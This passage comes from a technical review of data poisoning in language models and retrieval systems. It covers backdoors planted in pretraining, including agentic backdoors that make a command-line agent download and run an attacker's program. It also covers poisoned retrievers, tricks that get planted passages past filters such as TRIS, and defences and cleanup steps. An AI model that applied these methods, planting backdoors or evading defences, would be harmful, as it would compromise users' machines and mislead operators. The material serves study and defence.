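| Model size | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1%, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
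| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The base-model results bear on the dispute over share and number, though the experiment wasn't designed to settle it. At the lowest share, the effect nearly quadruples from the smallest model to the largest. But the largest model also had 20 times as much training text, so the same share meant 520,000 poisoned tokens instead of 26,000. Comparing models that received similar amounts of poison narrows the gap. The 65-million-parameter model with a 0.01 per cent share received 260,000 poisoned tokens and moved 9.5 points, while the 709-million model with a 0.001 per cent share received about 284,000 and moved 11.1. Other pairs match less well, such as the 150-million model, which moved 16.0 points on 600,000 tokens, and the 1.3-billion model, which moved 11.2 on 520,000.

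Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. About 40 per cent of the shift remained in the smallest model and 14 per cent, or 2.6 points, in the largest. With three pairs of brands and 20 test questions each, a shift of 2.6 points is hard to distinguish from noise. Planted text without labels marking the question and the answer would be harder to filter, but it left no shift in the largest model after instruction tuning.

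A rare trigger and a general preference may behave differently because they face different amounts of competing text. If N poisoned documents and M clean ones bear on the same behaviour, the poison's share of the relevant text is

N / (N + M)

No clean text contains an invented trigger, so the model learns about it only from the poisoned documents, however large the corpus is. For a car maker with a million clean mentions, 250 planted documents are 0.025 per cent of the relevant text, and that share shrinks as the corpus grows. The same asymmetry applies in later training, where clean conversations can include many balanced answers to questions about products but never show the model how to respond to the trigger, because they don't contain it.

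This explanation is plausible but untested. It also has to account for how easily the poison shifted the base models. They may have shifted easily because few web pages compare two brands in the question-and-answer form that both the poison and the test used.

### When the share matters

The share may be the better measure when the damage is to the model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a model predicts clean text when a share ε of its training text is corrupt. They defined the damage as

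Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a clean model) − 1

and found that it roughly follows a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ.

By a simple argument, a should be 2. Training on a mixture minimises (1 − ε) times the clean loss plus ε times the loss on the poison. A small ε moves the best weights by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, like the bottom of a bowl, so moving a small distance raises it in proportion to the distance squared. Cutting the poison to a tenth should therefore cut the increase in clean loss to a hundredth.

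Their own training runs, on models of the same general design as Olmo, gave a fractional exponent that changed with training time and model size. To explain this, they exactly solved a simpler problem, linear regression on heavy-tailed data, where a few extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Clipping the extremes limits the influence of poison but also discards information. The best amount of clipping depends on ε, which produces a fractional exponent.

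The exponent a depends on how the amount of data grows relative to the number of dimensions in the model, and on q, which describes the tail (a larger q means fewer extreme examples). If the two grow in step, a = q/(q + 2). If the amount of data first grows far larger than the number of dimensions, a = 2 − 2/q. For q = 4, these exponents are 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the poison's share to a tenth reduces the damage about 5-fold in the first case and about 32-fold in the second.

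In the first regime, the expected number of poisoned samples affecting each dimension is εD/P, where ε is the poisoned share of D samples and P is the number of dimensions. If D/P stays fixed, that number depends only on ε. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors. The link from regression to language models is also an unproved hypothesis, though some measurements support it.

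### What survives later training

Developers put a base model through post-training before the public uses it. Post-training usually includes instruction tuning, then training on human preferences, and often reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. A backdoor that disappears during these steps does little harm.

In 2024, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the first test of this for poison in the original corpus. They trained five sizes of model, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens with a poison share of 0.1 per cent, followed by clean instruction and preference training. They tried four attacks on separate models:

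- **Gibberish after a trigger** survived, in up to 100 per cent of responses. It still worked at a share of 0.001 per cent, or a million tokens.
- **Repeating the prompt after a trigger**, which could expose confidential instructions, also survived, and larger models leaked more.
- **False or biased comparisons without a trigger** survived as a consistent preference for the planted answer.
- **Obeying harmful requests after a trigger** did not measurably survive, although the trigger often made the model incoherent.

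The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the last behaviour, because the models were trained on only about 5 per cent of the full corpus. Models of every size were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the effect depends on the share of poisoned documents or on their number.

The surviving preferences seem to conflict with the near-total loss in the 1.3-billion-parameter model that Graf and colleagues tuned. Their earlier study used twice as much poison, a different set of comparisons and different post-training data, and any of these could explain the difference.

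Zhang and colleagues argued that poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training data was practical because an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia, which then made up 4.3 per cent of their source corpus. Wikipedia is 0.04 per cent of the final Olmo 3 mix, so the same edits would now reach 0.0026 per cent of that mix. That is far too little if an attack needs a 0.1 per cent share, but it is still about 150 million tokens, hundreds of times what the gibberish backdoor needed.

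Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakens backdoors. Pythia's German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, and how quickly it faded depended on how the poison had been spread. In Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples nearly eliminated a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning.

The team also simulated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. As few as 100 examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30 per cent, and 2,000 brought Pythia's close to zero. This test favoured the defender because the examples directly trained the opposite of the planted behaviour, whereas a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to correct.

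### Backdoors that make an agent act

The most worrying result on persistence concerns agents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an agent run a command on the user's computer. The command downloads and runs a program from the attacker, who can change what the program does at any time. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, then turned them into command-line agents with clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

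One trigger was a rare string, which the attacker must later place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which can appear in an ordinary request. The table gives results for a poison share of 0.1 per cent, as the percentage of prompts on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | File path | Rare string |
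|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

These figures look high because they cover 32 attempts. A rate of 92.7 per cent over 32 attempts is compatible with an average of about 8 per cent per attempt. An attacker whose trigger turns up in thousands of sessions could still do a lot of damage at that rate. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks, so routine testing would not reveal the backdoor.

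The poison worked much better when documents stated the planted rule as a technical fact in ordinary prose, which produced the results in the table. Imitation chat transcripts that showed the behaviour reached only 3.2 per cent with the file path and zero with the rare string in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training overwrites a response habit more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. The prose version is also harder to filter.

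They write that Souly and colleagues' backdoors survived post-training. But Souly and colleagues report that the German backdoor did not survive, and they did not test whether the gibberish one did. The evidence for survival therefore comes from the 2024 study and the agents.

These experiments used different behaviours and tests, but each includes a run with roughly half a million to a million tokens of poison.

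| Study | Model size | Planted behaviour | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 7 billion | Gibberish | 1 million | Survived post-training |
| Souly and colleagues | Up to 13 billion | Gibberish | 420,000 | Worked at every size; post-training not tested |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Brand preference | 520,000 | 11.2 points, then 2.3 after instruction tuning |
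| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Harmful command, rare string | 500,000 | 1.4 per cent of prompts after post-training |

An amount of poison that reliably makes a model produce gibberish therefore barely works for making it take a specific action. The last result also comes from a single run, in which 20 times as much poison did slightly worse, at 0.8 per cent. The figure of 250 documents applies to a very simple behaviour and is not a reliable estimate for other backdoors.

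None of these studies trained a model at the scale of current commercial ones. Olmo 3's mix is already 23 times larger than the biggest corpus that Souly and colleagues used. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that their largest model was also far smaller than frontier models, and that getting a model to produce gibberish with 250 documents does not show that the same number could teach it to steal data.

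The effect of model size also varies by attack. The agent backdoor grew stronger in larger models, and its designers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. But planted brand preferences faded more as model size increased. Many developers add a phase of training on high-quality text between the main training run and post-training, and its effect on poisoning is unknown.

### Backdoors in the embedding model

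Training poison can also affect a retrieval index whose documents are all genuine, because the embedding model that searches it has a training set of its own. Developers usually train such a model on pairs of questions and matching passages. For a question q with the correct passage p⁺, training reduces

loss = −log( exp(s(q, p⁺)/t) / Σ exp(s(q, p)/t) )

where s is the similarity score, t is a constant, and the sum runs over the correct passage and the others in the batch. This pulls each question towards its own passage and away from the rest. An attacker adds pairs in which a question containing a trigger has the wrong passage marked as correct.

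In the travel example, the hotel question normally has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), which retrieves the chunk with the hotel limit. If the question contains a trigger, a poisoned model might instead give it the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8). The chunk about receipts would then score 1.0 and the hotel chunk only 0.48, even though nobody has edited the wiki.

Early attacks combined a poisoned retriever with planted documents. In *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Clop and Teglia (2024) poisoned the retriever's fine-tuning so that questions on a chosen topic retrieved a document containing a prompt injection. In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever to link triggers to false passages they had added to the index. Llama 2, which they left unmodified, gave the attacker's exact answer to 77 to 90 per cent of triggered questions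 across four question sets, compared with 1 to 7 per cent with a clean retriever.

Users can even trigger a backdoor by accident. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) used ordinary grammar mistakes as the trigger. With 0.048 per cent of the corpus poisoned, questions containing mistakes often retrieved planted passages, while correctly written ones almost never did, so a developer who tests with well-edited questions would miss the attack. Training the retriever on near-miss passages, a common way to improve it, made it more vulnerable.

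A more recent attack needs no planted documents. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) fine-tuned two public retrievers on 27,500 clean examples and about 2,750 poisoned ones (9.1 per cent of the total). They tested the retrievers in a system where an agent searches several times before answering. In one version, the word "author" in a question made the retriever favour irrelevant passages. With the E5 retriever on HotpotQA, a score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 54.0 to 25.6 per cent on questions containing the word, and hardly changed on others. The word is common enough that users would trigger the backdoor without knowing it.

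Another version pushed one harmless existing article into the top three results. For at least 99.8 per cent of triggered questions, the article appeared in every search, even as the agent reworded its queries. Further fine-tuning on clean examples did not repair the retriever in the first version. After five passes through the clean data, its score on triggered HotpotQA questions was still 25.5 per cent.

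Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies the finished model, for instance through a public download site. This is realistic because many companies use free embedding models, but it differs from planting text on the web. These studies begin with poison already in the training data or the model, so they don't show how easily an outsider could get it there through a web page.

An attacker can also target the model that writes the answer. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning that teaches the model to include an encoded copy of the retrieved passages in its answer when a trigger appears. The attack changes neither the retriever nor the documents, so an operator who checks only the index would find nothing wrong.

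### Retrieved text that returns to training

Poisoned text can also pass from an index into a training set. Suppose the travel assistant tells employees they may spend 400 dollars, and the company later fine-tunes a model on conversations that employees rated as helpful. The false limit would be in the training data, and deleting the wiki page would not remove it. The same could happen on the web if people post an assistant's answers and a crawler collects them.

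The evidence for this route is indirect. Graf and colleagues showed in their rewriting test that generated text can carry a planted claim. Souly and colleagues found that a few dozen fine-tuning examples can be enough to teach a model a triggered behaviour, but a false hotel limit has no trigger and would compete with correct answers in the same logs. None of these experiments followed a planted passage from an index through an assistant's answer into a new model.

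If it does happen, the usual filters may not help much. Dolma 3's quality classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles chatbot conversations, so it might well rate an assistant's fluent answer highly. Filtering by source would also fail, because the copied answer has the web address of whoever posted it.

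## Defences before and after indexing, and what they stop

Most published defences against index poisoning act only after the retriever has returned a planted passage. Zhurekbay and colleagues, for example, assume a defender who can filter search results but can't control everyone who writes to the index. Operators can also act before a document enters the index, but there is much less experimental evidence on how well that works.

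### Checking where a document came from

A pipeline can detect a swapped file by comparing it with a published hash, as some of the image datasets described earlier now allow. This fails if the attacker can replace the hash along with the file. A digital signature is harder to forge. The author's software computes a signature σ from the document d and a private key that the author keeps secret. The pipeline then runs

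Verify(public key, d, σ)

A signature check returns "valid" only if someone with the matching private key signed exactly this document. If anyone later changes 150 dollars to 400, the signature is no longer valid.

A signature proves only who signed a page, so if the employee who wants a better hotel signs her false page with her own key, it passes the check. Signing helps only with a rule about who has authority over what, such as accepting only the finance team's key for travel limits. The rule works only if nobody has stolen that key and the finance team doesn't paste in text from elsewhere. Even in a signed spreadsheet, the figure a person sees can differ from the one the extractor reads, unless the operator runs a check such as Prism. The main drawback is that legitimate documents nobody signed also fail the check, including old policies, supplier manuals and most email.

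A more flexible approach attaches a trust level to each chunk and uses it in the ranking:

score(c) = cos(q, c) + λt(c)

Here t(c) is 1 if the author is responsible for the subject and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bonus. In the earlier example, the fake page scored 0.98 and the genuine chunk about the hotel limit scored 0.96. A bonus of 0.05 raises the genuine chunk to 1.01, so it ranks first. But the fake page is still in the top five, so the developer must also tell the model which passage to prefer. If the bonus is too large, useful pages by other authors rank too low. With λ at 0.7, the finance team's chunk about receipts would score 1.06 on the hotel question and outrank a colleague's accurate page about hotels.

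*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) tested a related idea for web search. The method looks for a large set of retrieved documents that don't contradict one another, and favours those the search engine ranked higher. A planted document in 25th place entered the final set for 12.3 per cent of questions, and one written to get past the contradiction check did so for 12.6 per cent. But a high search rank is only a weak sign that a document is trustworthy, because attackers can manipulate rankings.

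Operators can also quarantine new documents until somebody has reviewed them. If staff make 500 edits a day and each takes three minutes to review, checking them all would take 25 hours of work a day. A company would have to limit reviews to risky sources or to pages that state prices, limits or bank details. Reviewers need to read the extracted text, because the false claim may be hidden on the original page. A delay without review does little for a wiki page that nobody reads, but it can help where other people already watch the source, which is why Carlini and colleagues proposed holding back Wikipedia snapshots for a day.

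Separate indexes limit the damage an outsider can do. Questions about company rules could search only documents that the responsible teams maintain, and the assistant could search email only when the user asks about email. A stranger's message then can't supply the hotel limit. This defence depends on the software sending each question to the right index, and the assistant will miss a correct answer that exists only in an email thread. Training pipelines can similarly extract comments separately from articles.

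*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) recommends authenticating sources and verifying provenance because several later filters have proved ineffective. That is a reasonable argument for trying these measures, but the survey does not test them.

### Filtering by wording and similarity

Once a planted passage is in the index, an operator can look for signs that somebody manufactured it. Removing exact duplicates, as noted earlier, does not stop PoisonedRAG. A perplexity filter instead discards unpredictable text. For a text of n tokens,

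perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ))

where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. Garbled passages score high. In an example that Hu and colleagues give, a passage from the Joint-GCG attack scored 94.8, while the genuine Harry Potter text averaged 23.4. But the passages from their own attack, Confundo, averaged 13.1. A filter strict enough to remove those would remove most of the genuine text first.

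Embedding outliers are no more reliable as a warning sign. A passage aimed at one question has to be close to that question in the embedding space, and so do the genuine passages that answer it. In the running example, the fake hotel page and the passage stating the genuine limit have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the fake page is not an outlier.

Several passages planted for the same question are easier to spot than a single one, because they tend to resemble one another more than legitimate passages do. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity to filter the search results for each question. It sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings and removes a cluster whose members are suspiciously similar. A measure of shared wording is meant to keep it from discarding legitimate passages that are grouped with a single planted one.

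TrustRAG then prompts the language model to write down information about the question from its training, compare this with the remaining passages, and discard passages that conflict or are irrelevant. The table shows PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (%) on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of retrieved passages planted | No defence | Clustering only | Clustering and model check |
|---|---|---|---|
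| 20% | 73 | 50 | 9 |
| 40% | 93 | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 97 | 3 | 1 |
| 80% | 98 | 19 | 1 |
| 100% | 98 | 6 | 2 |

Clustering is least effective against a single planted passage, because there are no near-copies to reveal it. The model check makes up for this, but it depends on what the model learned in training. When every retrieved passage was planted, the full system still answered 83 per cent of the questions correctly, and those answers can't have come from the search results. Llama answered 70 per cent of the same questions correctly without retrieval. A model has no such knowledge of private documents.

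Filtering also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. Clustering alone lowered accuracy on clean search results by up to six percentage points, though it raised accuracy for one of the nine combinations of model and question set. With the model check added, accuracy was at least as high as without any defence, but answers took about twice as long.

### TRIS

In September 2026 Bin Munir and colleagues proposed TRIS, which puts three filters between the retriever and the language model:

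- **Clustering.** A second embedding model re-embeds the retrieved passages, and TRIS keeps only the largest of three clusters.
- **Opening words.** TRIS discards a passage if its first 20 tokens largely repeat the question.
- **Model check.** A language model answers the question from memory, then judges each passage separately. TRIS drops a passage that strongly contradicts the model's answer and keeps it if the model is unsure.

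By default, the model check runs only when the other two filters disagree. The team planted five passages per question and retrieved 50. The table gives percentages.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 67 | 87 | 64 |
| Attack success, TRIS | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Correct answers, no attack | 76 | 74 | 82 |
| Correct answers, attack without defence | 33 | 13 | 32 |
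| Correct answers, attack with TRIS | 74 | 58 | 76 |

Most of this success comes from the filter for opening words, which alone reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 67 to 4 per cent. The filter works because the attack starts every passage with the question, so an attacker can avoid it by rephrasing the question. In a separate test of rephrased passages, the attack succeeded on 45 per cent of questions without a defence and on 32 per cent with clustering and the opening-words filter. Running the model check every time lowered the attack's success rate to 15 per cent and raised correct answers from 43 to 61 per cent, but added 16 to 19 seconds to each answer.

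In that test, the clustering filters removed about 17 passages per question. Only 2.5 of these were planted, and the other 14.5 or so made up roughly a third of the 45 genuine passages. A question with plenty of good evidence can still be answered after that loss, but the filter may discard the only chunk that states the hotel limit.

TRIS failed when the retriever returned five passages, with attack success rates of 85 and 93 per cent in two settings. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of clustering so few passages. Another likely cause is that the five planted passages filled all five places. If TRIS rejects everything, it falls back on the unfiltered results, which in this case would all be planted.

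Like TrustRAG's, the model check is weak on events after the model's training. It returned no verdict on any of ten questions about such events. It removed no genuine passages, and the filters that need less computation still caught all 30 planted ones, but a false page that doesn't repeat the question would be more likely to get through. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on HotpotQA used passages that copied the style of a genuine article and changed only the answer, as the page "Updated travel limits" does.

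Bin Munir and colleagues also retested TrustRAG with its model check switched on and found no clear difference from TRIS over 30 questions. They withdrew any claim that TRIS is better than TrustRAG against attackers who adapt.

### Voting among passages

A system can limit the influence of each passage by having the model read them separately. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question ten times, each time from a different passage. Seven answers are A, two are B, and one is "I don't know". If an attacker replaces two of the passages that supported A with passages supporting B, A still wins by 5 to 4. Replacing three gives B a 5 to 4 victory. In general, A is certain to win after r replacements if

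a − r > b + r

where a and b are the original votes for A and its closest rival. Here r must be less than (7 − 2)/2, or 2.5. The result holds whatever the replacement passages contain, so the attacker gains nothing from clever wording.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, extended this idea to written answers. Their system, RobustRAG, can't tally matching answers, because it would treat "150 dollars" and "The limit is 150 dollars a night" as different. One version extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that occur in enough answers, and asks the model to reply using only these words. Another builds the reply one word at a time, combining the model's next-word probabilities across the passages.

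The guarantee applies to individual questions. The researchers worked out every reply the system could give if an attacker inserted one passage, with any content and in any position, among the ten retrieved. They certified a question if all these replies were correct. With the Mistral 7B model and the keyword version, they certified 38 per cent of questions about recent news and 26 per cent of Natural Questions. For multiple-choice news questions, which use plain voting, the figure was 71 per cent. The uncertified questions are not necessarily vulnerable. In tests, at most 15 per cent of actual attacks succeeded.

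RobustRAG's effect on accuracy depends on the task. On the news questions, ordinary RAG scored 69 per cent without an attack, the keyword version 71 and the next-word version 62. For short biographies, where a good answer combines many details, a quality score fell from 78.4 to 64.8 with the keyword version and to 71.2 with the better next-word version. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. It also has difficulty with questions that need facts from two passages, because neither passage is enough alone. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones.

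Voting relies on good passages outnumbering planted ones. When an attacker controls five of the ten retrieved passages, RobustRAG can certify nothing. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, attacks on RobustRAG succeeded on 27 per cent of Natural Questions when a fifth of the retrieved passages were planted, and on 83 per cent when all were.

A company wiki could fail this assumption with one planted page. Suppose the assistant retrieves the real limit, the false limit and eight passages about parking. The eight produce "I don't know" and drop out, leaving two answers. In its standard settings for short answers, RobustRAG keeps a keyword if it appears in at least

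min(0.2n, 3)

of the n answers that remain. For n = 2 the threshold is 0.4, so both "150" and "400" pass, and the model has to choose between them. An attacker who can create ten pages could outvote the real policy entirely. Counting one vote per author instead of one per passage would help, provided that the pipeline has kept reliable provenance and the attacker has only one account.

### Detecting poison from the model's activations

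*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of poisoning in the language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute from the text, while the model prepares an answer. The team recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, both when genuine passages led to a correct answer and when planted passages led to the attacker's answer. They trained a small neural network to tell the two apart. For a new question, the detector compares the activations with labelled examples and gives the question the label of the closest one.

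RevPRAG flagged 98 to 99 per cent of poisoned answers and 0.6 to 1.9 per cent of correct ones on Natural Questions, across five models with at most 13 billion parameters. This is a strong result against the attacks in RevPRAG's training data, and operators can retrain it when new attacks appear. It needs access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a model through another firm's service can't install it.

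Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who check its alarms. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is poisoned, and the detector catches 98 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million answers, it would raise 98 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. The published false-alarm rate covers only correct answers, and the rate might be higher or lower for answers based on a genuine but outdated policy.

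### Newer attacks and attackers who adapt

CRCP, the attack that Nie and colleagues designed to survive chunking and reranking, also gets past several defences. They tested it on three question sets with four language models. Besides TrustRAG, they tried three other defences. InstructRAG has the model reason about how the passages support an answer. AstuteRAG combines passages with the model's own knowledge. SeCon-RAG filters passages by meaning and then resolves conflicts.

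| Defence | CRCP success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 89–96 |
| InstructRAG | 72–86 |
| AstuteRAG | 70–78 |
| TrustRAG | 68–79 |
| SeCon-RAG | 65–79 |

CRCP does this without any component aimed at these defences. Nie and colleagues say that TrustRAG fails because it compares passages, while CRCP needs only one good passage. That can't be the whole explanation, because TrustRAG's own tests included attacks with a single passage. With GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 4 to 8 per cent of questions in those single-passage tests, compared with 69 to 77 per cent for CRCP in the later study. CRCP's more convincing text may account for much of the gap, but the two studies also used different pipelines.

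Paraphrasing is easy to apply but does little to stop the Confundo attack. When Hu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the retrieved passages, the attack's success rate fell from 88 to 76 per cent. Paraphrasing the question as well reduced it to 73 per cent.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and writes text to defeat it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for RAG, gave about half of 47 studies on poisoning, prompt injection and provenance a good rating for testing such attackers. The tests vary greatly in difficulty, and so do their results:

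- *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) had GPT-4 and human writers paraphrase the planted texts, and reports that its filter, RAGuard, remained highly effective.
- *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) made planted passages less similar to one another in order to defeat its clustering defence, RAGDefender. It reports that the defence held up better than its rivals.
- *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence that an attacker can defeat just by reading its specification.
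- *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found that three adaptive attacks did no better than the ordinary one. In a second round, with just one layer of the defence switched on, only one of the three faced the layer it was meant to evade.

Paraphrasing is a mild test, because the attacker isn't searching for text that the filter accepts. *TriShieldRAG* cites earlier machine-learning research in which ten published detectors all failed once attackers optimised against the statistic each one measured. Bin Munir and colleagues tested an attacker who knows roughly how TRIS works, but not one who knows its exact thresholds or its second embedding model. Only RobustRAG's guarantee covers an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and it applies only to certified questions and a limited number of planted passages.

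The usual measure of success can also miss damage that a defence causes. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. They found that defences sometimes introduce attacker-favoured answers that did not occur without them. A filter might do this by removing the genuine hotel policy and leaving the false page. If a defence lowers the number of successful attacks from 60 in 100 to 30, it may have prevented 30 and caused none, or prevented 40 and caused 10. Dahal and Xiong also found that the ranking of defences can change with the criteria for success.

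### Official guidance

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends ten practices for protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use, and discusses both web-dataset attacks that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. The table lists the recommendations most relevant to poisoning.

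| Recommendation | Evidence that it stops poisoning |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and record provenance | Plausible, with little direct testing in RAG systems |
| Verify hashes | Reliably detects swapped files; rejected about 60 per cent of the images still online in one older dataset |
| Sign data and later revisions | Detects forged or altered text, but not a false statement by an authorised author |
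| Control access | Keeps outsiders from writing to a source; the insider in the *ConfusedPilot* test had permission |
| Encrypt data and store it securely | Protects data in storage and transit, but has no effect on text that the pipeline loads normally |
| Look for anomalies before using data | Works in tests on garbled or repetitive text, much less well on short, fluent claims |

Hash checking has the clearest support, because it blocks a specific attack and researchers have measured its drawbacks. Most of the other measures are worth having because they protect data from people who should not be able to change it, and access control in particular can make an attack impossible for most outsiders. They offer less protection on a wiki that every employee may edit, where someone can enter the false hotel limit through a valid login.

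The agencies' list doesn't include reading passages separately or checking search results with a model, which have more experimental evidence. An operator could combine the two approaches by restricting who can write to the index for important subjects, then applying voting or filters to the results. Bin Munir and colleagues suggest a similar combination, in which TRIS removes suspicious passages before RobustRAG aggregates the rest, but they have not tested it.

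## Removing poisoned material after it has been ingested

Suppose the finance team discovers the page "Updated travel limits" and deletes it from the wiki. The assistant may still tell employees that they can spend 400 dollars a night, because it answers from copies that the pipeline made earlier, and those copies remain after the page is deleted.

### What a deleted page leaves behind

To find the copies, the company needs a lineage record that links the page to everything its software has made from it.

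| Copy | What it holds | What the lineage record must store |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks and embeddings | The sentence with the false limit, and its vector | The page's ID and version, on every chunk |
| Cached answers | "400 dollars a night", kept for reuse when someone repeats the question | The IDs of the chunks behind each answer |
| Summaries | A model's overview of the travel rules, written from several pages | The ID of every page that went into it |
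| Agent notes and chat logs | The false limit in new wording | The IDs of the chunks the model had received |
| Backups | The whole index as it was on a given night | The date of the backup and the date the page arrived |

Searching the copies for "400" is a poor substitute for this record, because a summary might say only that the hotel limit has more than doubled.

Chunks are the easiest copies to remove, because each one comes from a single document. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deleting all of a document's old chunks before loading an edited version. Otherwise, if an edit shortens a page from five chunks to four, the old fifth chunk may stay in the index.

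Vector databases, which store the embeddings, seem to carry out such deletions reliably. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records in 270 trials on five databases, and none reappeared in the top 40 results. The team also argues that a deleted record keeps influencing searches, because deleting it changed the top five results more than deleting a similar record did. This is weak evidence because the deleted record had ranked first and the similar one outside the top five, so a database that deletes perfectly would show the same difference.

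Deleted data often remains on disk. In *Ghost Vectors* (2026), Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues deleted 500 records from the database ChromaDB and then recovered all 500 embeddings from its index file. This is mainly a privacy problem, since searches skip entries marked as deleted. Backups are a greater poisoning concern because a backup made before the deletion still holds the page as a live entry. An operator who restores that backup after a hardware failure also restores the false limit.

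Summaries are harder to clean because one summary can combine many pages. Some RAG systems use a language model to extract names and facts from documents and link them in a graph, often with descriptions that merge several sources. In *Lightfoot*, Allu (2026) reviewed 17 such open-source systems. Only five let an operator delete a document, and none of the five had documentation or tests of whether the resulting index matched one that had never contained the document.

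Allu's own system, Lightfoot, has no merged descriptions. Each entry depends only on passages still in the index, so for two sets of documents A and B,

index(A ∪ B) after deleting B = index(A)

In a system that does not merge descriptions, deleting a tenth of the documents in an 11,402-passage collection took 14 seconds, and the result was identical to a fresh index of the remaining documents. LightRAG, which merges descriptions, needed 3.7 hours and 2,187 language model calls for the same deletion.

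Even a system without merged text can fail this test. HippoRAG 2 links each name to a limited number of similar names. On a synthetic collection full of near-identical names, deletion left it with 565 fewer links than a fresh index, because the system did not replace the links to deleted names. A planted page could therefore displace genuine links, and deleting the page would not restore them.

### From deleting the page to testing the answer

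A company that has found a planted page can remove it in five steps:

1. **Stop serving it.** Block the page's ID in the search and switch off cached answers about travel. This takes effect at once, while the rest may take hours. Keep one copy of the page outside the index for the investigation.
2. **Identify the copies.** Follow the lineage record, and check everything else that the same account has written.
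3. **Delete them.** Start with the wiki page, or the next full crawl will load it again.
4. **Rebuild.** Write new summaries from the remaining pages, build a clean index and switch the assistant to it.
5. **Test.** Ask the affected questions again in several wordings, and look at the retrieved passages as well as the answers. A model can give the right answer once while the false passage is still in its prompt.

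*資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge-base contamination"; Eric, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, shows what happens without the rebuild. The test used an invented refund policy with an approved version that allowed refunds for 30 days and an outside editor's unreviewed version that allowed 180. Eric ran five queries in each of four states.

| State | Valid policy at the source | Policy in the searchable copy | Queries that read the 180-day version |
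|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30 days | 30 days | 0 of 5 |
| Poisoned | 180 days | 180 days | 5 of 5 |
| Revoked, not rebuilt | 30 days | 180 days | 5 of 5 |
| Revoked and rebuilt | 30 days | 30 days | 0 of 5 |

In the third state, an administrator who checked only the source would have concluded that the problem was over. But this is one author's small synthetic demonstration. The search followed fixed rules and returned a single passage, so the five runs in each state could hardly differ. The experiment shows how a revoked policy can stay in use, but not how often that happens in real companies.

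In practice, the delay before old text is removed depends mostly on the pipeline's schedule. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured an average lag of 3.54 milliseconds between metadata and embedding updates in a system that stores the two separately. A daily crawl or a failed rebuild can leave the old text in place for far longer.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

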